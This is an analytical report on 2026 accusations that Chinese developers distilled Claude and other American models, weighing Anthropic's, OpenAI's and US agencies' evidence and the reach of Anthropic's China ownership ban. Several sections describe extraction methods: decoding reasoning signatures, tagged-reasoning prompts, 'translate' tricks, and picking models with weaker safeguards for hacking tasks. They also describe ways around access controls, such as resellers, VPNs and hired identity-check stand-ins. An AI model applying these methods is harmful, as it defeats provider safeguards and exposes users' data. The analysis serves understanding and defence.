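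Some of the prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others asked for politically safe ways to answer questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these responses to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Few customers outside China would need such material, which supports the claim that a Chinese developer was responsible, but not that the developer was DeepSeek. Anthropic did not say when the exchanges took place or which DeepSeek model they were for.

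In September 2026, Anthropic reported many more exchanges, over 12.1 million in 14 days in July, or about 860,000 a day. It described two activities.

The first was extracting reasoning traces. Claude's API returned a coded reference to its reasoning, called a thinking signature, so that a later request could draw on that reasoning without showing it to the customer. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

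Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude. These customers had chosen a DeepSeek model in coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, which let a model work on a user's files. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text that identified these tools, tagged the users, and sent selected users' requests to Claude Opus. Anthropic said that DeepSeek collected the exchanges for training and that the customers probably did not know.

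Anthropic supported this with examples of requests it had received. One came from an employee of a Chinese technology company and contained internal plans for its main AI programme. Another exposed working credentials for a Russian government database and came from someone handling data for an agency associated with the defence ministry. Other relayed requests came from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau.

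These people could confirm the story by comparing their records with Anthropic's, but a supplier to the Chinese police has little reason to help an American company prove its case. Ordinary programmers who used DeepSeek through the same tools would be better sources. If they saved their sessions, researchers could check, without relying on Anthropic's logs, whether some of the answers looked more like Claude's than DeepSeek's.

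The rise from 150,000 to 12.1 million is not a reliable measure of how much DeepSeek's copying grew, because Anthropic gave no period for the first count and did not say how much of the second consisted of relayed customer requests. Coding tools can generate many requests for a single task. Accounts are hard to assign to a single developer, because some in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi.

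### R1 and the models after it

The US government has repeated and extended these accusations. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The September 2026 advisory then stated that DeepSeek had distilled American models to train R1 and V3.

The advisory's details do not fit that statement well. The NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them came out after R1, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 that July. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the clearest candidates on the list for a role in the original R1.

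The agencies may have been counting updated versions, since DeepSeek kept both names in use. It released a new R1 in mid-2025, and FDD mentions claims by some developers that this version drew on Google's Gemini. That would explain the Gemini 2.5 entries, but not GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after even the updated R1. The skills on the agencies' list are also mostly ones such as legal work, creative writing and question answering, while R1 became famous for maths and code.

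Neither DeepSeek nor the other five accused companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

Just Security takes the February 2026 disclosures as clear evidence that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true of later models, but exchanges from July 2026 cannot have trained a model released in January 2025. The exchanges make earlier copying somewhat more plausible, since a company willing to copy once may have done it before, but they don't show that it happened.

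The public record establishes only that the original R1's base model was trained on web pages containing OpenAI model outputs, which DeepSeek admits. Deliberate distillation is plausible, given Microsoft's reported observations in autumn 2024 and the gaps in DeepSeek's account of the later training stages. OpenAI has had the best evidence since January 2025, but what it has made public does not settle whether deliberate distillation happened.

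The case is stronger for the models DeepSeek was developing in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each linked accounts on their own services to DeepSeek's staff, and Anthropic described how the company extracted reasoning. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, found "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were distilling American models. Toner, who directs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, relied on the labs' own reports. Those reports are good grounds for thinking that DeepSeek collected American models' answers on a large scale, but it is less certain that DeepSeek trained on them. Anthropic named three versions of Qwen that it believes Alibaba improved with Claude's reasoning, but it did not name any DeepSeek model.

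## Did Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies work?

DeepSeek's staff should have had no access to Claude or the GPT models under the American companies' own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the places where they offer service, and neither list includes China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they operate. Chinese companies kept using Claude, often in ways that an ownership rule could not prevent.

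### Blocking by country

OpenAI at first did little to enforce its list of supported countries. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that in June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that it would begin blocking their access in July, and that Alibaba and Zhipu promptly invited those developers to switch to their models. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives the starting date as July 9 and lists North Korea, Iran and Russia among the other countries affected.

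The block also caused trouble for people who tried to obey it. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received a warning but used several API keys for different projects and could not work out which one was producing the forbidden traffic.

A country block depends on where a customer is, so a Chinese company could open an account through a subsidiary in Singapore, send its requests from there and technically comply with the rule. Anthropic said in 2025 that companies from restricted regions were using foreign subsidiaries in this way.

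### The 50 percent test

Anthropic's new rule bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from a place where Anthropic does not offer its products. According to the announcement, this "includes" organisations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* names the four countries most affected, but the rule's wording covers every place missing from Anthropic's list of supported locations.

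Anthropic gave three reasons for the ban. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever the companies operate and whatever their staff would prefer. A subsidiary could use Claude to build applications that end up serving the Chinese military and intelligence agencies. It could also distil Claude to improve Chinese models.

Direct ownership is simple to count, but there are two common ways to count indirect ownership. Suppose that a company headquartered in Beijing owns 80 percent of a holding company in a supported country, and that the holding company owns 60 percent of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company's economic share of the Singapore firm:

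$$0.80 \times 0.60 = 0.48$$

By this method the firm is below the threshold, so it passes. The other method is to look for a majority owner at each step. The Beijing company can outvote everyone else in the holding company, which can outvote everyone else in the Singapore firm. The Beijing company therefore controls the Singapore firm, and Anthropic would have to refuse the firm.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the regional policy part of every business contract, but neither they nor the announcement explains how to calculate an indirect stake, so it is unclear which method applies. The second method fits the announcement better, because the announcement's general wording is about control, and the Beijing company can still give orders with a 48 percent economic share. The word "includes" also lets Anthropic refuse a firm with a smaller Chinese stake if it thinks that stake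 amounts to control.

Other cases are just as unclear. If three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20 percent of a firm, together they own 60 percent, although none of them controls it. The announcement refers to ownership by "companies", which suggests that Anthropic would add the stakes together. A Chinese citizen, however, could own an entire Singapore start-up without triggering the percentage test, which counts only companies' stakes.

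In practice, Anthropic decides which companies the ban covers. Its business customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity, and it can suspend them if it reasonably believes they have broken the regional policy. It accepts no liability for losses a suspension causes. A firm with a complicated ownership structure therefore takes a risk if it builds a product on Claude without asking Anthropic first.

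### What the rule cost, and who followed

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would affect revenue by "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), a story by the news agency AFP carried by TRT World. AFP did not say what period the executive's estimate covered. The executive also expected Anthropic to lose some business to competitors, The Decoder reported. The Financial Times said ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be among the companies affected. The ban applied to both direct customers and those who used Claude through cloud services.

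Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years' experience at international firms in China, told AFP that no major American AI company had publicly imposed such a ban before. He thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest, partly because the affected Chinese groups were already choosing Chinese models. In a later WIRED article, *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for generating code, which suggests that demand for Claude was stronger than Cook's comments implied.

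Cook also expected people to ask whether other companies should take a similar approach, but other companies do not appear to have done so. OpenAI still bases its restriction on where customers use its API or offer access to it. Neither Google nor Microsoft seems to have announced an ownership test for its own models. Microsoft sells Claude through its Foundry cloud service and tells customers that Anthropic's regional policy may apply to them, but that is Anthropic's rule for its own model.

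A customer whom Anthropic turns away can try a competitor. The Information reported that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code in April 2026 and switched within days to Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI did not require customers to show identification.

### How resellers supply Claude

Most people in China who want Claude do not have a Singapore subsidiary, but they can buy access from a proxy reseller. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, by Qian, who researches AI policy at the Oxford China Policy Lab, is the fullest account of this trade. A customer changes one setting in their software so that requests go to the reseller's server instead of Anthropic's, and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The reseller forwards each request through an account that appears to be outside China and sends back the answer.

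Resellers depend on a chain of specialists. Account merchants register Claude accounts in bulk or buy existing ones. Other suppliers provide foreign phone numbers to receive sign-up codes, and card merchants arrange payment from abroad. Programmers study Anthropic's software to find out how its detection has changed. The reseller spreads requests over many accounts and tries to retire each one before Anthropic flags it. Few participants run more than one or two parts of this chain.

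Anthropic's terms forbid unapproved resale. Such resale is also illegal in China, where AI services must register and pass a security assessment. But Qian writes that most resellers escape punishment and that larger ones face more risk.

Resellers usually charge one yuan, or roughly 14 American cents, for tokens that cost $1 from Anthropic. Qian found several ways they can afford this. They collect the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gives new API accounts, buy unused allowances, and exploit discounts meant for companies and universities. They also divide a $200 monthly subscription among several customers, since a subscription provides far more use per dollar than paying by the token. Some buy accounts that criminals opened with stolen cards, which cost them almost nothing. Reselling the $5 credit at one yuan per dollar brings in only about 70 cents, so it is profitable only when creating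 an account costs less than that.

Some resellers cheat, so a customer who orders Anthropic's expensive Opus model may get a cheaper Claude model, or even a Chinese one, labeled as Opus. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German security research institute. On a medical test, the resellers' supposed Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent, while Google's official service scored about 84 percent.

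Resellers also make money from transcripts, which they can record because every prompt and answer passes through their servers. Records of programming sessions are especially useful for training because they contain real tasks, failed attempts and solutions that a person accepted. Several Chinese developers have said that resellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the transcripts.

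Qian cautioned that nobody had verified systematic sales of this kind. Uren, who relied on Qian's article, stated more firmly that resellers sold users' logs to Chinese model makers. The most specific evidence came in September 2026, when Anthropic named SenseTime as a buyer and said that MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's, so Anthropic inferred that MiniMax had set it up to collect transcripts. The inference is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic did not name the shell company.

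### Why banning accounts achieves little

In February 2026, Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 accounts that sent traffic through both its API and other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic called this design a "hydra cluster" because a new account replaced each one it banned. The three developers Anthropic accused that month had used about 24,000 accounts for their 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account, so a copier would lose very little when one account was banned.

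Anthropic says it now tries to find the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can act against all of them together. This works better than banning accounts one at a time, but when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Qian thinks the suppliers can replace a banned reseller within hours.

Uren expects anything short of an outright ban to have limited effect because the resellers have many kinds of customers. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists buy from them, as do AI developers that want to copy Claude. Even if Washington deterred all of those AI developers, the other customers would keep the resellers in business, and the resellers would keep accumulating transcripts.

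In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide. Concern about unauthorised Chinese access was reportedly one of the government's reasons (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*). Uren thinks the controls probably prevented Chinese copying, but only because they prevented almost everyone from using the models. The government had lifted the controls by June 30.

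The prices partly support Uren. If Anthropic's restrictions had made Claude scarce in China, it should cost more there than elsewhere, but it costs much less. However, the low prices make the resellers' service look like a better deal than it is, because customers also give up their data and may not get the model they paid for.

### Identity checks and their burden

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and business registration number, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore could give all three truthfully. The published requirements do not mention shareholder records, so Anthropic would still have to find out for itself who owns the business.

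Resellers can get past the selfie check as well. Qian describes agents who travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit people to complete the checks in person. A similar trade already existed for the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, where merchants sold iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. Anthropic also checks only some users, and Qian writes that she could still use Claude from mainland China through a Singapore connection without triggering a check.

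Large companies found ways around the rule. On July 2, 2026, the Financial Times reported that the payments company Ant Financial had given employees corporate Claude accounts connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance did not provide access itself, but it let engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, which they used through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. Both details come from unnamed sources. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* describes them as people familiar with the matter and, for ByteDance, five employees. Anthropic was trying to close these routes at the time.

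The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* describes reports of hidden code in Claude Code that could flag users who were in China or had links to a Chinese lab. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called it an experiment from March 2026 against account abuse and distillation, and said that stronger safeguards had since replaced it. After the reports, Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, which suggests that Anthropic's rule had not kept them out.

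These measures also affect people who have done nothing wrong. A customer in a supported country may have to give a passport and a selfie to Persona, the outside company that runs the checks. A check can fail because of a blurred photo, an expired document or a mistyped registration number. Anthropic allows repeated attempts and appeals, and says it does not train models on the data. An appeal can correct a mistake about who owns a firm, but a firm with a Chinese majority owner cannot win one by showing that it has behaved well.

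Evading the ban also harms some people outside the dispute. Anthropic says resellers use API keys stolen from legitimate businesses. Qian warns that criminals can reuse the faces of people recruited for identity checks to open fraudulent bank accounts in their names.

### The rule against its three reasons

The rule probably did most to address legal compulsion. It ended open sales to subsidiaries that were honest about their owners, and if the executive's estimate was right, those sales were substantial. ByteDance's expenses scheme may be a sign that open sales had ended, since a company that could buy corporate accounts would have little reason to reimburse individual engineers. But Ant's accounts were very close to what Anthropic had set out to stop. The restrictions also lead some users to turn to resellers, which leaves their prompts and Claude's answers with intermediaries. The Chinese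 authorities could probably compel many of these intermediaries to hand the records over.

The evidence on military and intelligence use is less encouraging. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who asked Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of one person's movements. Moonshot passed the request to Claude. No ownership test could have caught this user, who had no Anthropic account and apparently did not know Claude was involved.

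In another case, Anthropic banned a research platform that gave scientists in unsupported regions, some of them at military institutions, covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days. Anthropic did not name the countries, so the case is evidence about regional restrictions in general, not China in particular. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Institutions of the kind Anthropic wanted to exclude were still using Claude, although nobody can count how many others the rule discouraged.

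The rule had the least effect on distillation. Chinese AI developers were already barred by location, and the campaigns that Anthropic has described relied mainly on false accounts and resellers, not on openly declared subsidiaries. The largest campaign it has measured took place between May and July 2026, well after the rule took effect. The rule does let Anthropic close a foreign subsidiary's account on ownership alone. Without it, a developer's subsidiary could have opened an ordinary business account and mixed copying with legitimate work, and Anthropic would have had to prove the copying before refusing service. But the rule may not have made copying more expensive, because resellers charge developers less for genuine Claude access than they would have paid as lawful customers.

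## What did the 2026 disclosures say about other Chinese developers?

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US security agencies had accused eight Chinese developers of copying. Anthropic named seven of them: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies added StepFun, a Shanghai company that makes the Step models. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic's account of its own traffic, which outsiders cannot inspect.

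### Moonshot and MiniMax in February

In February, Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax. Moonshot's requests focused on coding, data analysis, computer vision and tool use (getting a model to operate other software). They came from hundreds of accounts of several types, so they did not look like a single campaign. Anthropic said Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

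Anthropic named Moonshot because metadata in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It did not say which staff or what kind of metadata. A match on a personal email address would be much stronger evidence than a match on a city and job title.

Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic cited metadata, "infrastructure indicators" and the timing of the traffic, which it said matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A company copying Claude would want the newest model, but a reseller's customers might too. The match with MiniMax's product plans is better evidence because it points to one company.

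### Alibaba in June

Anthropic made its next accusation in a June 10 letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. The letter became public two weeks later through press reports, including a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), which cites CNBC, Anthropic counted about 28.8 million exchanges from about 25,000 fake accounts between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic linked the operators to Alibaba and its AI lab.

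Anthropic called this the largest known distillation attack on the company. It also told the senators that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, a Claude model unavailable to the general public. The number of exchanges is weak evidence for that forecast.

### Seven developers in September

On September 10, Anthropic raised its figure for Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. It said Alibaba had added a fixed instruction to each request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before answering, and had saved the results as training examples for Qwen. At its peak, the campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. The requests covered software engineering, long multi-step tasks and kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips.

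Part of Zhipu's campaign was aimed at hacking skills. Anthropic said that before Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model, it turned public records of software flaws into "capture-the-flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a test system. Zhipu then had another American lab's best model solve them and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. It had first tried Anthropic's stronger Fable model but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose the other two models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

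This account makes Fable look good, but it includes an admission that an older Claude model was easier to exploit. Anthropic separately warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Even if both statements are right, they don't show that the copied answers gave GLM-5.3 that ability.

The table sets out Anthropic's charges against the six developers other than DeepSeek. All the figures are Anthropic's own.

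| Developer | Alleged conduct | Period | Exchanges | Grounds for naming the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Collected reasoning traces for Qwen; used Claude in its own AI research | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | "High confidence", no details |
| Moonshot, February report | Collected answers on coding, tool use and vision, and later reasoning traces | No dates | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matching senior staff's public profiles |
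| Moonshot, September report | Passed Kimi customers' requests to Claude; extracted reasoning traces | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | "High confidence"; the traffic included Kimi customers' requests |
| MiniMax, February report | Collected answers on coding and tool use | No dates | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, fit with product plans |
| MiniMax, September report | Ran a reseller through a shell company | No dates | No count | The reseller offered only American models |
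| Zhipu | Extracted and cleaned reasoning traces; had Claude write and grade tasks | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | "High confidence"; Anthropic describes employees' choices |
| Xiaomi | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | "High confidence"; the traffic included sessions with Xiaomi's models |
| SenseTime | Bought users' transcripts; had Claude write its distillation software and run training | No dates | No count | No details |

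Anthropic gave clearer grounds for naming companies in February than in September, when it mostly stated its confidence and described what each company had done. In some cases, the conduct itself identifies the company. Few organisations other than Xiaomi would have had copies of large numbers of private sessions with Xiaomi's models. But many of the sessions had passed through routing services, which give programmers access to many companies' models through one account and could also have kept copies. Anthropic did not explain how it ruled that out.

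### What Anthropic published

Anthropic's February post contained conclusions and one approximate prompt but no logs, although Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". In September it described more of the copiers' methods. One lab, which Anthropic did not name, tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Another copier asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages.

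These descriptions help other providers recognise an attack, but they do not help anyone check who was behind it. The September report's disclosure about a China-based network of fake dating apps is more useful because it lists web domains, a network address and app package names that security companies can search for in their own records. Anthropic published no comparable list for any of the distillation campaigns.

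One reason for the difference is that many unrelated customers share a proxy reseller's network addresses, so a published list could cast suspicion on them. Another is that copiers would learn from it which accounts to abandon. But Anthropic could have published some evidence at little risk, such as the dates when the traffic rose and fell. Outsiders could then have compared those dates with the companies' product releases, as Anthropic says it did for MiniMax.

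### Why the counts do not rank the copiers

Moonshot's 23 million exchanges are nearly seven times Zhipu's 3.4 million. But Anthropic counted Moonshot's over as many as 92 days and Zhipu's over 17, so their daily averages are much closer, at about 250,000 and 200,000. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, yet its daily average was more than three times as high. Anthropic did not explain why it chose a different period for each company. The choice affects these comparisons because counting more days increases the total, while counting only the days around a peak increases the daily average.

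The June letter and the September report both cover May 1 to June 5, so adding their Alibaba figures would also count some exchanges twice. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter fell within the overlap, about 122 million of the later total would remain. If those all took place in the 56 days after June 5, the average was about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period covered by the letter. Either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Anthropic did not say which. If the second explanation is right, part of the increase came from Anthropic detecting more of the campaign.

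A bigger difficulty is that exchanges can serve different purposes. Alibaba's staff used Claude to build internal software, develop training exercises for reinforcement learning and study model designs. Anthropic called all 151 million exchanges "distillation attacks" but did not say whether that total included this engineering work. If an Alibaba programmer asked Claude to fix a bug, the request broke Anthropic's regional rules, but the answer may never have entered a training set.

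Anthropic said that most of Zhipu's 3 million exchanges with Claude over ten days in June were for cleaning reasoning traces. That implies more than 1.5 million cleaning exchanges, but Anthropic counted 770,609, about half as many, passing through the software Zhipu used for cleaning. Zhipu may have sent each trace to Claude several times, in which case the number of requests would be several times the number of training examples.

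Moonshot's total includes both relayed customer requests and deliberate extraction. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, or about 30,000 a day. That is an eighth of its average daily traffic between May and July. If the ten days were typical, most of Moonshot's traffic had another purpose, but Anthropic presented this period as one instance and did not give a total for relayed requests.

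The counts can also be too low. There is no count for SenseTime because it allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations, which Anthropic would have seen as those users' own traffic. A developer that bought all its data this way could copy a great deal without appearing in the figures. Accounts that send few requests are also hard to notice. Moonshot spread its 300,000 relayed requests over 5,380 accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan, so each averaged fewer than six a day.

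If Anthropic's attributions are right, the totals are therefore good evidence that Chinese developers used Claude heavily. They don't reliably show which developer copied the most, and they give little indication of how much any model gained.

### The users whose data reached Claude

Anthropic also accused Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek of exposing their own customers' data. Some Moonshot customers who put questions to Kimi received Claude's answers, apparently without knowing it. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. It may also have relayed requests to Claude for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. Anthropic did not say how Moonshot chose which requests to relay.

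The Kimi user Anthropic linked to the Chinese military had uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites. Another user, an engineer building a system for a large state-owned company, revealed internal code and working passwords or keys belonging to several major Chinese companies.

According to Anthropic, Xiaomi used its own MiMo models to answer customers, then replayed the sessions through Claude. It had Claude reconstruct the programmers' working environments, tidy long conversations and write both sides of new ones. The replayed sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users writing in at least a dozen languages. Many of these users had reached MiMo through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic found no indication that Americans' data was exposed.

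Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to collect this material, because most of the copying began as the trial was ending. The timing is weak evidence for this, since companies often use free trials to attract customers, and Xiaomi might have decided to use the sessions only after it had them.

Anthropic was one of the outsiders that received the data, and it examined enough to describe individual users' projects. The resellers that carried the requests could probably read them too. Anthropic said the practices were likely to breach privacy laws and the developers' own terms, but it did not name a law. European users could test Anthropic's account by asking Xiaomi or Moonshot who has received their personal data, which EU law entitles them to do. A truthful answer would be evidence independent of Anthropic.

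### What the US agencies added

Two days before Anthropic's September report, the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on six developers. The agencies named StepFun, which Anthropic's reports do not mention, but did not name Xiaomi or SenseTime. They said the six had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024, but gave no count for any one company.

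The agencies were more specific about which American models each company had used:

- Moonshot had used 18 models since mid-2025, including GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3.
- Alibaba had used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen's programming, customer-service dialogue and image creation.
- MiniMax had used Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 for its M2 model. It had also tried to trick Claude Code into believing that it was a MiniMax product.
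- StepFun had used nine Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding of its Step 4 model.
- Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

Some of this must have come from a source other than Anthropic's published reports. Anthropic cannot see traffic to GPT, Gemini or Grok, and it had dated Alibaba's campaign to 2026, not late 2025. The agencies also described the copiers' internal systems, which an American lab would have trouble fully working out from incoming requests alone. According to SecureWorld, these included software that chose the cheapest route to a model, stripped identifying data from requests and spread StepFun's sessions over a pool of employee accounts.

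That does not prove that the agencies relied on their own intelligence. Just Security notes that in February Google had documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. The labs also share unpublished information with the authorities. Copiers also used American models to write their software. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation pipeline, so Anthropic could have learned about such systems from the code.

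Other parts of the advisory closely follow Anthropic's February post. The agencies repeated that MiniMax had switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. According to CyberScoop's summary, they also said that Moonshot had sought skills including agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis and computer vision, all of which Anthropic had already listed. The agencies were probably passing on Anthropic's findings on these points, so their agreement adds little independent support.

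The advisory and Anthropic's report do not support each other on whether Moonshot used Fable. The advisory says that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for Kimi K3, as the White House had already alleged. Anthropic's report says that only one distillation case involved Fable, and it mentions Fable only in Zhipu's case. It says Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus. Anthropic makes Fable and should have the best records of who used it. The agencies may have had information that Anthropic did not, or Anthropic may have left it out of its report.

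The list of models also covers different kinds of conduct. One of the 18 models listed for Moonshot is GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. Moonshot could have run that model on its own computers, without false accounts or a proxy reseller. The agencies did not explain why they included its use in an account of "malicious" distillation.

The agencies' most consequential judgement was that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web stresses that awareness is not direction, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. CyberScoop says that Beijing "tacitly encouraged" the practice, which is a stronger claim than the agencies made, because officials can know about a practice without approving of it. The agencies did not say when the government became aware. Awareness in late 2024, when they say the campaigns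 began, would mean much more than awareness after Anthropic's post in February 2026, when anyone who followed the news knew of the allegations.

The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much effort a company put into collecting answers, not how much of the finished model came from those answers.

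### OpenAI's case against Moonshot

On September 30, OpenAI said that a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning had begun in the first week of July. The operators exploited a bug, since fixed, that let them decrypt one conversation's reasoning in another. Johnson reported that on July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the campaign's pattern. By July 28, when it said it had stopped the campaign, OpenAI had identified 15,000 suspicious users.

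The two-day figure averages four prompts per user, far too few to stand out by volume. OpenAI did not publish a total that anyone could compare with Anthropic's, and a few prompts could each have yielded a long reasoning trace.

OpenAI wrote that the activity was "consistent with" distillation. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Ruberry's article summarizes this as an accusation that Moonshot had used wide-scale distillation to improve its models, but OpenAI's wording leaves open who ran the rest of the campaign and whether anyone trained on the results.

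Still, the charge against Moonshot is the best corroborated of any against a developer other than DeepSeek. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of using a very similar trick on Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic both saw Moonshot's activity in July, on separate services with separate logs. The trick alone does not identify Moonshot, because Anthropic says DeepSeek used it too and outside researchers found a similar flaw. The labs also exchange information, so OpenAI may have known of Anthropic's suspicions when it attributed the activity to Moonshot.

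### Replies and silence

The six companies were silent about the advisory. Moonshot and MiniMax had also given no immediate reply in April when a State Department cable mentioned them, GMA Network reported. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation but had no answer by publication. Xiaomi and SenseTime do not appear to have publicly answered Anthropic's September report.

Alibaba did not respond in June even to the Global Times, a sympathetic Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute. He said distillation was common in the industry, Chinese companies used lawful data, and Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". He did not address the 25,000 accounts. The article also quoted the Foreign Ministry spokesman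 Guo Jiakun, who in April had called the White House's accusations "groundless".

The companies' silence is not an admission, since a detailed denial could reveal how they train their models, and any statement might be used against them if Washington imposed sanctions. But the question for Moonshot and Xiaomi is whether they sent their customers' conversations to an American company. That is narrower than whether distillation is legitimate, and they could answer it without disclosing anything about their training methods.

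## How much of Chinese models' ability comes from copying?

An American lab's logs can show that a Chinese developer collected answers from the lab's model, but not how good the developer's own model would have been without them. To measure that, the developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers. None of the accused companies appears to have published such a comparison, so any estimate must rely on indirect evidence. The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 has produced more of this evidence than any other dispute.

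### Kimi K3 and the eighteen days

Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026. In blind comparisons, developers preferred it to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding (building the visible part of a website or app), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) ranks it second to Fable on a test of office work. But CyberScoop quotes Moonshot as saying that K3's overall performance still trailed both American models.

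Six days after the release, Kratsios wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). He also described an internal platform that let Moonshot switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. He did not explain how the government got this information.

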